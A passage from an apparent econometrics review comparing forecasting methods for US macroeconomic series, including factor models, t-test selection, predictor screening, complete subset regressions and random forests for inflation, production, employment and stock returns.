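Leroux and colleagues tested two other uses of the t-test. One kept only the factors whose t-statistics exceeded 1.96. The other screened the predictors one at a time before extracting the factors, as Bai and Ng had done. The study used 134 monthly US series and 120-month windows, and forecast each month from 1970 to 2014. The next table gives MSFEs for forecasts three months ahead, relative to those of an autoregression.

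| Method | Industrial production | Employment | Change in consumer price inflation | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest factors, number chosen by BIC | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| Factors that pass a 5% t-test | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Factors from screened predictors, c = 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Complete subset regressions, k = 20 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
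| Average of all forecasts | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

T-testing the factors made no consistent difference. Across these four targets and a second measure of inflation, at seven horizons, it gave a lower MSFE than using the largest factors in 19 of 35 cases. One month ahead, it was worse for all five targets. Using BIC to choose how many of the largest factors to keep is also a form of selection, so the comparison can't show how selecting affects forecast accuracy compared with not selecting.

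Screening the predictors helped when they had predictive power. With a critical value of 1.65, it lowered the MSFE in 11 of 14 cases for production and employment, but in only 6 of 21 for inflation and stock returns. This fits the earlier calculations. When most candidates are worthless, those that pass a one-at-a-time screen are mostly noise, and the factors built from them are no better.

For the two activity series, complete subset regressions beat the largest factors in 13 of 14 cases. For stock returns, 20 predictors per regression were far too many, and using one predictor per regression usually did best at horizons of six months to a year. The best amount of shrinkage therefore differed greatly between targets, even with the same candidate predictors and sample length.

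### Machine learning and the inflation surge

Stock and Watson concluded in 2012 that further gains would have to come from non-linear models or from coefficients that change over time. Random forests, which are non-linear, have since done well at forecasting inflation. *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* uses a large monthly database of US series to compare them with ridge, the lasso, factor models, bagging and complete subset regressions. It also includes benchmarks without predictors, such as a random walk, an autoregression and a model with a slowly changing trend and volatility. The random forest was more accurate than all the other methods.

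This result supports averaging rather than selecting once, but it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Unlike a bagged pretest, a random forest uses random subsets of the predictors, and its trees can represent relations that a linear regression misses. Bagged linear regressions did worse than the random forest in the same comparison, so averaging over resamples can't fully explain the forest's advantage.

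Boaretto and Medeiros (2023) forecast Brazilian inflation both directly and by adding up forecasts of its components. Machine-learning methods were more accurate overall than traditional time-series models, and adding up the component forecasts helped mainly in volatile periods. The pandemic and the rise in inflation that followed were a severe test for any method estimated on calmer years. From the start of the pandemic, a random forest that used both aggregate and component inflation did especially well at intermediate and longer horizons.

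One possible reason is that trees limit the effect of extreme values. In a linear regression, an error in a coefficient distorts the forecast more when its predictor is far from the mean. A tree forecasts with an average of past outcomes, so its forecast stays within the range of outcomes in the sample even when an irrelevant indicator jumps. For the same reason, a forest can't forecast inflation higher than any in its sample unless the forecaster transforms the data.

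Later research has looked at how the trees are combined. In *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest*, Beck and Wolf (2025) replace the equal weights on the trees with unequal ones, some of them negative. Estimating weights can make forecasts less accurate, for the reasons behind the forecast combination puzzle, so a test of this method has to include the equally weighted forest as a benchmark.

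### Results that recur and results that vary

The most consistent result is that the unrestricted regression forecasts poorly. It beat the autoregression on fewer than one in seven of Stock and Watson's series, and its MSFE was 17% above the historical mean's in Elliott and colleagues' forecasts of stock returns. A forecaster with dozens of candidate predictors therefore has good reason to restrict the regression in some way.

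Selecting predictors usually gives better forecasts than using them all, but a smoother method is usually better still. Bagging and Bayesian averaging beat the pretest for the typical series in Stock and Watson's study, the simple average beat BIC selection for most of Kim and Swanson's targets, and averages of small regressions beat AIC and BIC selection for stock returns. The gains over selection are mostly a few per cent of the MSFE. With a single predictor, however, Lukas and Hillebrand found that the plain pretest often beat ordinary bagging.

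Results differ much more between targets. Methods that use many predictors improve forecasts of production and employment the most. They barely improve forecasts of stock returns, and Leroux and colleagues found that none of them beat an autoregression for exchange rates.

The studies' results differ most for inflation. Stock and Watson, and Leroux and colleagues, found little or no gain from extra predictors, while Kim and Swanson's factors lowered the one-month-ahead MSFE for consumer prices by 10% to 14%. This may be partly because Kim and Swanson forecast the inflation rate, while the other two studies forecast its change. The benchmarks also differ, and the ARMA(1,1) result shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter.

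The effect of the horizon depends on the period. In the two studies that evaluate forecasts from the mid-1980s to 2008 or 2009, the advantage of factors over an autoregression fades as the horizon lengthens. Leroux and colleagues, whose test starts in 1970, found the opposite for industrial production, where the relative MSFE of their factor forecast fell from 0.88 one month ahead to 0.65 a year ahead. Stock and Watson's full-sample estimates also suggest that factors were more useful before 1985. Factor forecasts one quarter ahead beat the autoregression on more than three-quarters of the series in that earlier period, compared with 59% in the later one.

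Recessions change the ranking as well. In Kim and Swanson's one-month forecasts, combinations of factors and shrinkage were best for 7 of the 11 targets in recessions, and averaging methods were best for none. In expansions, averaging methods were best for five. Leroux and colleagues found a similar split for employment two to four months ahead. In recessions, factors that passed a t-test gave the most accurate forecasts, with MSFEs 32% to 36% below the autoregression's. The rest of the time, averages or medians of many forecasts were best. An average moves less than the forecasts that go into it, which helps in ordinary months but hurts when employment is falling fast. A forecaster can use this only by recognising a recession as it begins, and the evaluation periods contain few recessions to learn from.
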